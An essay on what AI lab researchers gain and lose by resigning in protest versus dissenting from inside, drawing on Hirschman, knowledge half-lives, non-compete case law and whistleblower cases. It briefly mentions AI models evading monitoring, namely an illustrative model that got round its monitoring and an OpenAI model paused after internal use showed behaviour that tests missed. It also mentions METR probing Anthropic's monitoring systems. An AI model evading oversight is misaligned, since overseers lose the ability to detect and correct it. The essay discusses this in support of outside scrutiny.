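# What AI researchers lose in knowledge and credibility when they leave in protest

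## The choice between leaving and staying to object

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In recent years several of their researchers have resigned and publicly disagreed with their employer's conduct. Two well-known departures came days apart in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a letter warning that the world was in peril, and OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times essay, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

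A researcher who leaves in protest can usually speak more freely than before, but no longer sees what happens inside the company, and what they know becomes more out of date each month. The company can also dismiss them as disgruntled or out of touch. A colleague who shares the worry and stays may know a good deal but be able to say little of it in public. Which of the two gives managers, lawmakers and the public more information is a separate question from whether resignations slow AI development, since a resignation could add a lot to public knowledge without changing the pace of work.

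### Five courses of action

Suppose a researcher who works on a lab's safety tests comes to think the company is acting dangerously, perhaps by giving a new model wide access to the company's code and computers before testing is finished. Besides saying nothing, she has five options.

A researcher who objects to her employer's conduct can leave in protest, publicly giving that disagreement as her reason. Hitzig did this when she left OpenAI, citing its emerging advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users. The case of Sharma, a senior safety researcher, is less clear-cut. His letter said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but, as Entrepreneur noted, he did not specify why he was leaving.

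She can also leave quietly, without stating her disagreement in public. From outside, this looks like any other change of job. Two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours of each other in the same week as Hitzig. Entrepreneur put them in the same story as the two protesters, Sharma and Hitzig, but gave no reason for the co-founders' departures. They may have left over safety, money or exhaustion, and their appearance in that story doesn't show which.

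The other three courses keep her in the job. Refusal means declining a particular task or project while remaining employed, such as running a training job or putting her name to a test report. Internal dissent means objecting to managers, colleagues or the board through channels the public does not see, such as a memo, a question at a staff meeting or a letter to a director. Any count of dissent based on news reports will therefore be too low. Public dissent while employed means criticising the employer or the industry openly, under one's own name, without leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports a small case from September 2026, in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and two people who still worked there replied in agreement.

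A person can do several of these in turn. She might write a memo, then refuse a task, then resign and publish, but doing them in the reverse order is harder.

### Exit and voice

The standard vocabulary for this choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm, an association or a state gets worse, people can exit by no longer buying, resigning their membership or moving away. Or they can use voice, which means staying and calling for improvement. Loyalty is whatever keeps people in and complaining when they could leave. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* explains that Hirschman was correcting both economists, who watched sales and forgot that unhappy customers can complain, and political scientists, who watched protests and elections and forgot that unhappy members can leave. Hirschman also thought that exit weakens voice, because some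 of the people who leave would otherwise have complained. When the most dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, for example, officials in the public system may even welcome the drop in complaints.

Hirschman firmly favoured voice over exit as a way to convey information. In a 1974 follow-up essay to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, later reprinted (Hirschman, 1980), he decided that the book had been too timid in favouring voice. One of his reasons concerns services that people start demanding before anybody knows how to provide them well, such as day care for small children. Parents cannot easily judge its quality, and providers do not really know what good care consists of either, so the problem is less to protect the customer than to educate the producer. A complaint in words can do that, but a silent departure conveys almost nothing. If dissatisfied customers keep switching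 between equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and may never notice that anyone is unhappy.

Both points apply fairly well to AI labs. Nobody has settled how to make very capable models safe, so a lab, somewhat like the early day-care provider, needs to hear in some detail what is wrong. Researchers also move between rival labs. If one person leaves lab A for lab B in disgust and another makes the opposite move for the same reason, neither lab's head count changes.

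Exit and voice are an awkward fit for a protesting researcher, though. The oldest objection is that they are not alternatives, which Brian Barry argued in *Review Article* (1974), a long critique of the book's internal logic. As Schoppa recounts the argument, a person decides separately whether to go and whether to speak. They can therefore leave silently, leave and complain, stay and complain, or stay silent as things get worse, whereas Hirschman had mostly discussed two of these combinations. A protest exit combines exit and voice. Refusal doesn't fit neatly into any of the four combinations, since the researcher withdraws from a task but not from the company, and may or may not explain why. Hirschman was aware that some departures are silent and others are not. In his essay he welcomed a study, then under way, of high-level resignations from the American and British governments since 1900,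 which was to separate silent resignations from those made with a reasoned declaration of dissent.

Barry's correction is right that leaving and speaking out are separate decisions at the time a researcher resigns, but it leaves out how leaving limits what she can speak about later. A customer who gives up on a make of car can still look at next year's model and judge it about as well as anyone. A researcher who resigns cannot look at the model her old lab is training now, so both her parting statement and everything she says later draw on what she saw up to her last day. She can stay this month and still resign next month with a month's more knowledge, but once she resigns, she can return only if the lab will have her.

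The audience also differs, since much of the later theory asks whether exit or voice makes the organisation itself give way. Schoppa discusses a formal model that William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published in 2017, in which voice has power only when the speaker could credibly leave. He thinks this goes too far, because people who cannot leave sometimes organise, and their complaints then have a lot of influence. Both positions concern leverage, which can work without informing anybody. The model is illustrated with the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could take its money abroad, without the family having to say so. A star researcher could have similar leverage over a lab. If she got a dangerous project stopped by letting the lab know she might leave, the result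 might be excellent, but the public would learn nothing.

### Why outsiders need insiders

This matters more because outsiders largely cannot see for themselves what happens when labs use their newest models inside the company, often before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of work these models do: AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that support the rest of this work. The paper cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was widely used within the company during the later stages of the model's development. A fault in a model doing this work could spread to later models.

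The law covers only part of this. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what developers should disclose or make public about internal deployments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that most disclosure duties begin when a company releases a system externally. After release, users also provide informal scrutiny by finding problems and complaining about them publicly, which doesn't happen when only employees use a model.

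An episode at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders miss. The company had paused internal use of a model that could work alone on long tasks, and then restored limited access. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitored internal use had revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests missed. Outsiders might expect to read about those tests in a published safety report, but the more telling evidence came from watching the model at work, which people inside the company were in a position to do.

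Labs let some outsiders test their systems. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their safety filters. These arrangements produce useful findings, but they depend on an invitation from the company, which has a say in what the visitor sees. Charnock and colleagues also suggest questions that labs ought to answer, including how long internal models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has seriously tried to fool the monitoring. A well-placed employee could probably answer some of these from memory.

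### What makes a statement worth believing

The signal value of a statement or act is how much it should change a listener's belief about the company, given who is speaking or acting, what that person could know and why they are doing it. The likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more probable the statement or act is if a claim about the company is true than if it is false. The listener multiplies their prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

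Suppose, with invented figures, that a senator thinks there is a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run. A researcher then says that the lab skipped it, and the senator judges that the researcher would be four times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. The odds become 4 to 4, so the senator should think the claim as likely to be true as false. If the researcher would have said the same thing whatever the lab had done, that ratio is 1 instead of 4, and the senator's estimate should not change.

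The first of the four parts of signal value is sincerity, or whether the speaker means what she says. People often judge this by what she gave up, such as a well-paid job. That sacrifice proves less if she had another offer or had already made a fortune. In his essay, Hirschman also observed that when the public interest is at stake, speaking out can become a reward in itself rather than a chore, which is why customers drop a food that tastes bad but protest about one that endangers health. A protester who finds the protest fulfilling may be entirely sincere, but listeners then can't judge how strong her evidence is by how much she gave up.

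Access means being in a position to know whether a claim is true, so it depends on the claim as much as on the speaker. A member of a safeguards team could know that a filter failed a test but might have no idea what the board discussed. Some claims require hardly any access. For example, an outsider who reads the news can also judge that competition between labs is reckless.

Currency is whether a claim is still true. A report of the lab's practices that was true in March may be false by September, even if the speaker was honest and well informed. Claims about past events, such as that the lab broke a promise last year, don't go out of date.

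The effect of an objection depends on who hears it. A memo may change a manager's mind without changing public opinion. Listeners also differ in what they can verify. The manager can check the memo against the logs, while a lawmaker who hears the same claims has to decide whether to trust the person making them.

Strength in one of these parts does not make up for weakness in another. Even a perfectly sincere speaker tells listeners little beyond her own state of mind if she had no way of knowing whether her claim was true. The table gives first guesses about the five options, each with a question that would test it.

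| Option | Sincerity | Access | Currency | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest exit | Looks strong. What did leaving really cost? | Good up to the last day. Did the job cover this claim? | Falls after departure. How fast? | Anyone. Do they still listen once the company has replied? |
| Quiet exit | Outsiders cannot tell. Do colleagues know the reason? | Good up to the last day. Does anyone ever hear of it? | Falls after departure. Does the person speak later, when it is too late? | Perhaps a few colleagues. Does the company ask why? |
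| Refusal | Looks strong. Does refusing carry a penalty? | Mostly kept. Does the person lose sight of the refused project? | Mostly kept. How soon does what they knew of the refused project go stale? | The team and its managers. Does word travel further? |
| Internal dissent | Mixed. Does the person soften it to protect a career? | Kept. Do managers start to leave the critic out? | Kept. Does the objection keep up as the project changes? | Managers, colleagues, sometimes the board. Do they act on it or file it? |
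| Public dissent while employed | Looks strong. Does the company tolerate only mild criticism? | Kept, if the job lasts. Does it? | Kept for as long as the job. Does the critic stay close to new work? | Anyone. How much may the person reveal? |

The last row of the table appears better than all the others, which is reason for suspicion. If researchers could keep the job, the knowledge and the public's attention all at once, it would be hard to see why anyone resigned in protest. Either the protesters have overlooked something, or speaking out from inside limits what researchers can say or how long they stay close enough to the work to know about it, in ways the table does not show.

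## What an insider knows and how fast it goes out of date

How fast a former employee's knowledge goes out of date depends mostly on its subject. What she knew about how well an unreleased model writes attack code may be worthless within four months, while her account of how managers treat people who object may stay accurate for years.

### Seven kinds of inside knowledge

Outsiders probably most want to know what unreleased models can do, and many people inside a lab know something about it. The researchers who train and test a model know the most, but their colleagues also learn plenty by using it for their own work, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos. On her last day, a researcher loses her login and can no longer try hard problems on the newest model. After that, like anyone else, she has to wait for the company to release the model before she can try it, and she can read only the test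 results that are published.

The first people to know about an incident are whoever noticed the model misbehaving, the security staff, and the managers they told. The news may then spread through internal chat. A researcher who leaves loses access to the logs, and she won't hear about later incidents unless the company discloses them or a former colleague risks telling her.

The monitoring, filters, access limits and human reviews that a company actually uses may differ from those in its published policy. The teams that run these safeguards know their weaknesses, while most other staff know only the safeguards that get in their way. A researcher who leaves can still read the company's descriptions and the occasional report by an invited outside tester, but she can't check whether anyone fixed the weakness she complained about.

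Fewer people know the plans for training and release. Many staff know when their own work is due, but only a small group knows the overall schedule and the reasons for it, so how much a leaver can say depends on how senior she was. Later announcements will show her which plans went ahead, but the company has little reason to announce the ones it dropped.

Anyone in the room hears what leaders say in private, and for a staff meeting that may be most of the company. A researcher who leaves can still repeat what she heard, but she can no longer compare what leaders say inside the company with what they say in public, and anything a friend tells her afterwards is second-hand.

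Almost everybody who has worked at a lab for a year or so knows something about its incentives and culture, such as who gets promoted and what happened to the last person who delayed a launch. No single document contains this knowledge, so a researcher who leaves loses little of it when she loses access to documents. Former colleagues can also keep her roughly up to date, since telling a friend that morale has dropped doesn't reveal a trade secret.

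Finally, an insider knows about past events, such as the lab skipping a test on a given date. This knowledge doesn't go out of date, but a witness who leaves loses access to the emails or log entries that would prove it. Their claims become harder to corroborate with documents or other people's accounts, so listeners have to rely more on the witness's word.

Someone who leaves a lab can keep up with its work mainly through its publications and former colleagues, and at Google DeepMind both have changed. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab has tightened its publication rules, so a former employee will probably learn less from its papers. Her old colleagues have also been leaving. According to Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers go, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who resigned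 from DeepMind two years ago may now have friends at three of its rivals and fewer at DeepMind. If she joins one of those rivals, she gets current inside knowledge again, but of a different company and under a new confidentiality contract.

### Capability growth as a rough clock

Capability is the only one of the seven kinds of knowledge with anything close to a public measure of how fast it goes out of date. METR publishes the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its more than one hundred tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% horizon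 is the task length at which that chance is one half.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. A doubling time of four months gives 8-fold growth in a year and 64-fold in two. METR's original estimate of seven months gives about 3.3-fold growth in a year and 11-fold in two. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean about 17-fold growth in a year. Four months seems a reasonable middle figure, because the new estimate rests on only 14 models and in March METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

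Suppose someone left OpenAI in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. METR gives that model a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Eight-fold growth would bring the best models to about 18 hours by August 2026. METR's chart can't be used to check this, because when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks do not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In August the chart still had no later entry. METR says that it may skip some models and that it may publish a measurement long after starting it. A former employee who relies on public measurements to stay current will therefore be out of date even on the models that anyone can use.

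Growth in capability is only a loose proxy for how out of date her knowledge is, so this does not mean that what she knows is eight times as stale after a year. A lab could go through three doublings without changing who reviews the code its models write, and what she knew about the reviewing would still be right. It could also dismiss its monitoring team a week after she left, with no change in the horizon. The tasks used to measure the horizon are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and METR warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as the ability to do a professional's day of work.

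A leaver's warnings about capabilities also stay true longer than her reassurances, because capabilities seldom fall. If she says the lab has a model that can break into a company's network, that will probably remain true for as long as anyone cares. If she says it has no such model, she could be wrong within months. Warnings about safeguards go out of date more easily. For example, the claim that nobody watches a model at night stops being true as soon as the lab puts someone on the night shift.

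Another delay falls between the day staff start using a model and the day the public can. During that time insiders know something about the model that outsiders don't, and after release anyone can find it out. Companies disclose so little about internal use that outsiders have no reliable way of knowing how long this lead usually lasts. If it were four months, and horizons also doubled every four months, an insider would be working with models that had about twice the horizon of anything on sale. Four months after resigning she would have no lead left, even if everything she had said about the model was still accurate. She could still make claims about past events, such as that the company had known about a dangerous ability for four months before telling anybody.

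### What non-compete periods suggest

A non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from joining a rival for a set period, reflects a company's rough estimate of how long that employee's knowledge stays valuable. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind enforces clauses of six to 12 months on some of its AI researchers. The simplest reading is that DeepMind thinks their knowledge is worth keeping from competitors for at least six months and perhaps a year.

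The true figure could be shorter or longer than that. A non-compete also stops a good researcher from working for a competitor, which is worth something to DeepMind even if she knows no secrets. *The Business Fallout from the Rapid Obsolescence and Planned Obsolescence* (Hodges and Taylor, 2005), a study of American law, points out that some employers write overlong clauses in the hope that fear of a lawsuit will keep people from leaving. But a company may also settle for a short period because it expects a court to reject a longer one.

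The bigger difficulty is that a rival and a senator want to know different things. A training method loses its value to a rival that has worked out something as good, but competitors' later discoveries don't affect whether the lab kept its promises, which is what a senator wants to know. The evidence also comes from a single lab. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta because they have their headquarters in California, where the law bars the enforcement of non-competes.

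Courts have also had to consider what a departing employee knows and how soon it goes out of date. A well-known case is *EarthWeb, Inc. v. Schlack* (1999), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Mark Schlack had spent about a year as the vice president in charge of content at EarthWeb, which ran websites for computing professionals, when he resigned in September 1999 to join a competitor. His contract barred him from working for any direct competitor for twelve months. According to the opinion, EarthWeb produced over 1,100 documents to show what Schlack knew about its content plans, licences and acquisitions, advertising, and technology. Schlack answered that he had hardly dealt with senior management and did not remember the details of the licences he had worked on. He also said that whatever he knew about the company's plans would soon be obsolete because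 the websites were constantly changing.

A protest would probably reverse these positions. An employer who wants to keep someone from joining a rival insists that he knows a great deal and that all of it is still valuable. If the same man becomes a public critic, the employer has a strong motive to call his knowledge out of date, which he has an equally strong motive to deny. Claims from either side about how fast knowledge ages deserve little weight when they suit that side's case.

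The judge refused to enforce the clause. According to Samson's summary in *EarthWeb, Inc. v. Mark Schlack*, he found a year too long because the industry changed so quickly and had no geographic borders, and because Schlack's success in his job had depended on keeping up with daily changes on the Internet. WilmerHale's *Non-Competition Covenants in Internet Time* quotes the judge as describing a year's absence from work in that industry as "several generations, if not an eternity". He seems to have had Schlack's own skills in mind as much as EarthWeb's secrets, since someone barred by contract from a fast-moving business for a year loses touch with it. A researcher who resigns and doesn't join another lab also loses touch with the field.

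Still, the case is weak evidence of how fast an insider's knowledge goes out of date. The judge had other reasons for his decision, including that Schlack's new employer was not a direct competitor as the contract defined it and that Schlack knew few secrets worth protecting. Hodges and Taylor complain that he called no expert on obsolescence and gave no specific basis for his view of the industry's pace except an earlier New York case. Another court enforced a one-year ban on the founder of a legal website. Millstein, Pisacreta and Neuburger (2004), in *e-Commerce Docket Sheet*, report that this court accepted a ban with no geographical limit because Internet business is national and even international. The Internet's lack of borders helped the employer in that case, though it had counted against EarthWeb.

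vLex's *When Does The Information Protected In A Non-Compete Agreement Become Stale* describes a later case under New Jersey law in which the court cited EarthWeb and said that a non-compete may not continue after the secret becomes obsolete. Hodges and Taylor wanted to go further and have courts appoint experts to estimate how long an employee's knowledge stays useful. Such an estimate for a frontier lab would be much better evidence than the length of a non-compete, which is for now the closest thing to a company's own estimate.

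### Rates of ageing by class

The half-life of an insider's knowledge is the time after which something they saw has an even chance of no longer describing the company. If the half-life is h months and changes come at a steady rate, the chance that an observation still holds after t months is (1/2)^(t/h). If the half-life were six months, for example, that chance would be one in four after a year and one in sixteen after two years.

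The half-lives below are estimates, and readers with better information can replace them. The figure for capabilities is the four-month doubling time, used for lack of a better measure. The figures for plans and safeguards fall within DeepMind's six to 12 months. There is less evidence for the longer half-lives. They rest mainly on the assumption that companies change their models more often than their leaders, and that leaders change their minds more often than companies change how they reward people.

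| What the person knew | Half-life (a guess) | Chance it still holds after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the best unreleased model can do | 4 months | 13% | 2% |
| Training and release plans | 6 months | 25% | 6% |
| Safeguards in use | 8 months | 35% | 13% |
| Weaknesses that an incident exposed | 12 months | 50% | 25% |
| What leaders think in private | 18 months | 63% | 40% |
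| Incentives and culture | 3 years | 79% | 63% |
| Past events | None | 100% | 100% |

Any of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of two. For safeguards, the half-life could be anywhere from four to 16 months, and the chance that an account still holds after a year could be anywhere from 13% to 59%. The order of the rows is probably still about right, and the gap between the top and the bottom is large enough that errors of that size wouldn't eliminate it.

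Insider knowledge goes out of date unevenly, because labs tend to change their safeguards in bursts, often just after something has gone wrong. OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model in July 2026 and then restored limited access. Within weeks, anyone who had left in June had an outdated picture of who could use that model and how, while someone who left in August might have had an accurate one for much longer. So it helps to ask a former employee both when she left and what has happened at the company since.

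Knowledge of an incident goes out of date only in part. If a model got round its monitoring on a certain day, that remains true, but it may not be able to do so again, because the company has probably tried to fix the problem. A researcher who has left can still describe the incident accurately in the past tense. Her listeners usually want to know whether it could happen now, and they have to infer that themselves, allowing for any fix.

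### Arguments that need no access

Some criticism, such as David Parnas's of missile defence software, hardly depends on inside knowledge. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization took on the work. In May 1985 it invited Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, to join a panel on the computing that such a defence would need. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects these essays, which explain why nobody could ever trust the software.

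He first contrasts software with older kinds of engineering. In an analogue device, such as an amplifier, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so an engineer can test it at a number of points and use mathematics to rule out surprises in between. A large program has a vast number of states, and no such rule connects them. It also contains too little repetition for engineers to test one small part thoroughly and then copy it, as they do with computer hardware.

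In practice, large programs become reliable because people use them, find the errors and correct them, and a missile defence would not allow this. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to repair the program while it ran. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change when it attacked. Parnas concluded that even if the builders succeeded, they could never be confident that they had.

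Reagan had stated the goal in public, and other computer scientists could judge Parnas's reasoning for themselves. Parnas wrote that his conclusions came from more than 20 years of research on software engineering, including more than eight on real-time software for military aircraft, and his case did not rest on secrets from the panel. People who had never sat on the panel reached similar conclusions. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* mentions Nobel Prize winner Hans Bethe among the scientists who thought the scheme would not work.

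Parnas's place on the panel did bring attention, since his was the first known resignation by a scientist the organisation had hired. His clearance for military secrets also gave listeners some assurance that he wasn't unaware of a classified answer to his objection. Unlike the essays, that assurance could go out of date, because the organisation might have found an answer after he left.

Time away from the panel did not weaken any step of Parnas's argument. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that in December 1985, more than five months after resigning, he told a congressional committee that the country could not be confident that the software would ever work.

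Some critics thought Parnas had spoken too early. They told the Los Angeles Times that he had judged a concept nobody had fully developed, and that the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. But Parnas was attacking a requirement that every design would have to meet, which was that the system work the first time without a realistic test. The critics' reply would have been fair if he had attacked a particular design. Four of his eight essays also considered advances that people might hope would rescue the project: better methods from software engineering research, artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proofs that a program is correct. He thought none of them would be enough.

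This kind of argument can still go out of date, but that depends on progress across the field, not on what one organisation does. A breakthrough in proving large programs correct would have weakened Parnas's case, and he could have read about it in a journal.

The closest equivalent in AI to Parnas's argument is the claim that no lab has a sound plan for alignment, which means getting a very capable model to do what its makers intend. An outsider can check much of this claim against published research, and a former employee can keep making it for years. It is somewhat less secure than Parnas's argument, because a lab could have secretly solved part of the problem, and stricter publication rules make this harder to rule out. Someone who has just left a senior research post can say that there was no secret plan when she left. A year later she can still make the rest of the argument, but she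 can't be sure that there is still no secret plan.

### Whether a new safety programme answers an old criticism

Claims about a lab's culture do depend on inside access, and companies can try to make them out of date. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he criticised his old employer for focusing on "shiny products" over safety, as Fortune recalled a year later. If a lab facing such a charge sets up a new safety programme, hires people for it and publishes its rules, it can then say, perhaps sincerely, that the critic is describing the lab as it used to be.

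Whether a new safety team refutes a departed critic depends on the complaint. A complaint that nobody was working on a certain danger stops being true on the day somebody starts. But if the critic said that the company always puts launch dates ahead of safety concerns when they conflict, creating a team doesn't refute that, because the new team may be overruled too. Evidence against that complaint would be a launch the company delayed because of a safety concern.

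How far a lab's actions should change a listener's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely those actions are if the lab has better priorities than if it still puts launches before safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener is 80% sure a lab puts launches first (odds of 4 to 1), and the lab then announces a safety programme. She thinks a lab with better priorities would have a 90% chance of announcing one, and a lab that still puts launches first would have a 60% chance, if only for the good press. Her odds fall by a third, to about 2.7 to 1, so she is still about 73% sure. If the lab instead delays a finished product for two months over a safety concern and loses sales, and she thinks this is four times as likely at a lab with better priorities, her odds fall to even. The delay is much stronger evidence than the announcement because a lab that puts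 launches first would find it much harder to imitate.

Parnas's later remarks suggest why a culture may outlast changes in programme. In a January 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), about a year and a half after his resignation, he explained why people went along with a project they did not believe in. The officers in charge saw their job as getting more funds for it. Scientists who knew the system Reagan had described wasn't real told Parnas that the project was good for their laboratory. A new office for software reliability would hardly have changed this, since it would have had its own budget to protect.

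His knowledge of that culture was also more current than the date of his resignation suggests. He had expected to lose his military contracts when he spoke out, but to his surprise he kept them, so he was still working in military research after he left the panel. He also had letters from old friends who thought any way of getting more research money was legitimate. A researcher who leaves a lab and keeps no contact with people in the industry couldn't speak about its culture with the same confidence after 18 months.

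The company's objection is stronger when its leadership or incentives have changed. If a lab replaces its chief executive, or starts to pay managers for catching problems before a launch, an account of the old culture may no longer describe the company, even if the witness left only six months ago. The guess of a three-year half-life allows for roughly a one in five chance of a change that large each year. A critic who repeats a 2024 charge in late 2026 should have more recent evidence for it, such as a safety commitment that the lab has since missed or the same story from someone who left more recently. The lab could answer by publishing dated cases in which a safety concern delayed a launch, with enough detail for outsiders to check.

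## How companies answer former employees

When a former employee publicly criticises a company, the company can answer the criticism, attack the critic or say nothing. If it answers, it usually says that she has the facts wrong. Companies that attack the critic usually claim that she is disgruntled, lost her job for good reason, was too junior to know, has outdated knowledge or broke a promise of confidentiality. Any of these claims can be fair, but each needs different evidence.

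| Reply | What it attacks | What would make it fair |
|---|---|---|
| She is disgruntled, or we dismissed her for cause | Sincerity | Poor appraisals written before she first complained, or a financial stake in the accusation |
| She was too junior | Access | Proof that her claim concerns meetings or systems she never saw |
| She is out of date | Currency | A dated change at the company on the point she raised |
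| She broke confidentiality | Her right to speak | The contract and the breach, which still leave open whether she is right |
| She has the facts wrong | The claim itself | The records, released fully enough for outsiders to check |

### The disgruntled employee

The tobacco company Brown & Williamson went to great lengths to attack the character of Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist who became its head of research in 1989 and was fired in March 1993. Wigand later accused its executives of publicly denying that nicotine was addictive when they knew it was. He also said they had kept coumarin, a flavouring he believed caused cancer, in a pipe tobacco because removing it would hurt sales. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast his account in February 1996, and Lautenberg (1996), in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*, put the transcript into the US Senate record.

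By then the company had hired investigators to search Wigand's past, and its lawyers had a 500-page dossier on him. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) lists headings including unlawful activity, lies on his résumés and mental illness. The contents ranged from an accusation of shoplifting to a letter he had sent a cutlery company about a damaged knife. The company gave the dossier to the Wall Street Journal, which checked the main claims and found scanty or contradictory evidence for many of the serious ones. The claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting was false.

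According to Brenner, a private investigator working for Wigand helped with that check, spending seven hours going through the charges with the Journal's reporter. She also writes that nobody at Brown & Williamson had checked the dossier for accuracy, though a company lawyer insisted that it contained no material inaccuracies. Some of the dossier was relevant to Wigand's credibility, unlike the letter about the knife. The relevant material included contradictions in his testimony about fire-safe cigarettes. He explained these by saying that he had first testified under a severance agreement and had since analysed more of the company's papers.

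People could believe much of Wigand's case without trusting him, because there was other evidence for it. A paralegal named Merrell Williams had taken thousands of pages of the company's confidential files without permission, and *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of medical journal papers on these and other tobacco documents about half a year before the broadcast. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine who worked on the papers, told *60 Minutes* that the company and its British parent had known 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. Company documents also recorded the use of coumarin in the pipe tobacco until at least 1992.

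Other charges came down to his word against someone else's. Wigand said that a company lawyer had rewritten the minutes of a scientific meeting to remove discussion of a safer cigarette, which the lawyer denied in testimony. He also described private conversations with the chief executive, whose lawyers called the accounts absolutely false. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that Wigand had a diary, which he said he had written within weeks of the events. Entries written that early would show that he had not invented the story after the company fired him, but they would still be his own account.

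Brown & Williamson told Wigand it was firing him for poor performance and communication. Its personnel records showed good appraisals for his first three years and bad ones in his fourth. His work could have got worse, or his managers could have started to punish him for objecting. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the date of his first serious objection and the appraisals from just before it.

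The same uncertainty applies to Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Facebook (now Meta) fired as director of global public policy in 2017. In March 2025 she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta replied that it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation had found her harassment allegations against an executive misleading and unfounded (1News, 2025). She said the company had punished her for making the allegations. A former supervisor cited indecision, shifting focus and a failure to hire staff, according to The Independent. Appraisals written before she reported harassment would be better evidence than a supervisor's account given eight years after her dismissal.

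An employee's accusation is still evidence even if she does hold a grudge. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee with no grudge would accuse her company of a particular wrong 20% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a listener who thought the wrong 20% likely before hearing the accusation should now think it about 71% likely. An angry employee might make the accusation 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. The ratio is then 3, and the same listener should move from 20% to about 43%. Brenner thought that anger and revenge often drive whistleblowers, yet saw little doubt about the quality of Wigand's scientific information.

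### Money and the charge of marketing

Companies also accuse critics of speaking for money. Meta called Wynn-Williams a disgruntled activist trying to sell books and said opponents of Facebook had paid her. A Brown & Williamson spokesman called Wigand a paid mercenary. CBS had paid Wigand $12,000 to analyse documents from a different tobacco company and had agreed to cover him in Brown & Williamson's lawsuit. Listeners should know about such payments. But an author who wants to sell books has a reason to tell a striking story whether or not it is true, so this motive matters mostly for claims that nobody can check.

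People sometimes dismiss warnings about AI as marketing, since a product that might be dangerous also sounds powerful. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), David Sacks, the White House's special adviser for AI, made the related accusation that Anthropic was spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work.

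Sacks was attacking a company that was still in the business. The charge is stronger against a researcher who has left if she kept her shares, joined a rival or is raising money for a company that sells protection against the danger. Its strength also depends on what she says. A warning that her old lab's models will soon outdo every human expert might raise the value of her shares, but a claim that the lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run would do little to promote the lab and would help a rival more.

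### The critic who was too junior

Frances Haugen was a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team. In 2021 she gave thousands of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the press, as MacLellan (2025) recounts in *Book fight*. Facebook first responded to her claims one by one in a written statement, which CBS News published as *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*. The statement contained nothing about Haugen herself and defended the company's spending on safety, its ranking of posts and its conduct before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

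Frances Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October 2021. Within minutes, according to ABC News (2021), Facebook put out a statement saying that she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. Facebook also said she had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question. Vice quotes a Facebook executive who compared her to a reporter who reads a colleague's story and then claims to be an expert.

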